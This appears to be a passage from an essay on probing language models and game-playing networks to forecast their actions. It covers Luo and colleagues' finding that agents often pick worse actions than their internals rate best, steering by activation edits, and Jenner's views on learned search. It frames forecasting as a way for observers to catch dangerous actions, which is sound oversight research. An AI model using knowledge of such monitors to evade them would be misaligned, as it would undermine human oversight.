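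When a model's output involves chance, the best available forecast may be a probability. *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering* (2026) trained probes to estimate how likely a model was to show a certain behaviour later in its response. The probes did much better than always guessing the average. An observer could use such a forecast to decide when to pay attention, without having a list of the model's next steps.

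### When a model knows the better action

Forecasting from a model's internal evaluation can fail even when the evaluation is accurate. In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained probes to read which action would lead to the best outcome. They tested three language models in a 5×5 grid, where the agent saw only neighbouring squares, and in WebShop, a simulated online shop. The probe identified the best action but the model chose a worse one in 34% to 58% of states in the grid and 40% to 44% in the shop.

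These figures imply that the probe's highest-rated action in the grid matched the model's choice in roughly 40% to 66% of states, depending on the model. In the shop, where the probe compared two products at a time, its ratings matched the model's choice in about half of cases, no better than chance. The worst model in the grid got stuck repeating the same moves in 81% of its runs, so an observer might have forecast its moves better by assuming that it would keep repeating them.

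As with Leela's forgotten puzzles, good information inside the network did not reliably determine the action. Luo and colleagues found that editing activations along the probe's direction had small, inconsistent effects. Edits based on how activations naturally differ between better and worse options worked more consistently, and in one model raised the average shopping score from 0.358 to 0.452.

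None of these tests had the board-shaped memory of the Sokoban networks, but they varied in the other two conditions:

| Test | What the observer predicts | Is there a definite answer? | Is the set of options fixed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned rhymes | The last word of a line | Yes | No, any word is possible |
| Men and colleagues | The next blocks in a plan | Yes | Yes, six colours |
| Arghal and colleagues | The next ten actions | Yes | Yes, four directions |
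| Okcu and colleagues | The current action | Yes | Yes, four directions |
| Esakkiraja and colleagues | Whether the model calls a tool | Yes | Yes, two |
| Luo and colleagues, grid | The best action | Yes, from distances on the agent's map | Yes, four directions |
| Luo and colleagues, shop | The better of two products | Only an estimate, from 40 sampled continuations per product | No, it changes with each page |

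In the shop, Luo and colleagues had to leave out searches because the model can type anything into the search box. Much of what language-model agents do in practice is more like typing free text than choosing one of four directions.

### Jenner's view of the safety value

Jenner wrote that the chess result was interesting scientifically but "only mildly useful for AI safety". He had hoped to learn how to understand complex algorithms in networks without tracing every detail. The project found look-ahead fairly easily but explained little about how Leela works, and he doubted that such a vague understanding would be directly useful for safety. He thought probes or similar methods might be an easier way to find the parts of a network that matter for safety.

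Jenner had also wanted a real example of learned search to study. But the usual safety concern is about a system with a compact, explicit representation of its objective, which could direct the same search towards a different goal. He thought Leela was unlikely to have such a representation, since any search it did would consist of methods specific to chess.

These reasons to doubt the chess result are convincing, but they apply less to forecasting. An observer who wants to stop a dangerous action doesn't need to know how an agent represents its objective, as long as the forecast is accurate and early enough. Jenner told Filan that general methods for detecting internal planning, and for finding where in a network it happens, would be useful. He described the signs of look-ahead in Leela as "unusually clean" because chess is a simple setting, and suspected that planning in a language model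 might look quite different. He thought similar work on language models would be much harder, but probably more relevant to safety.
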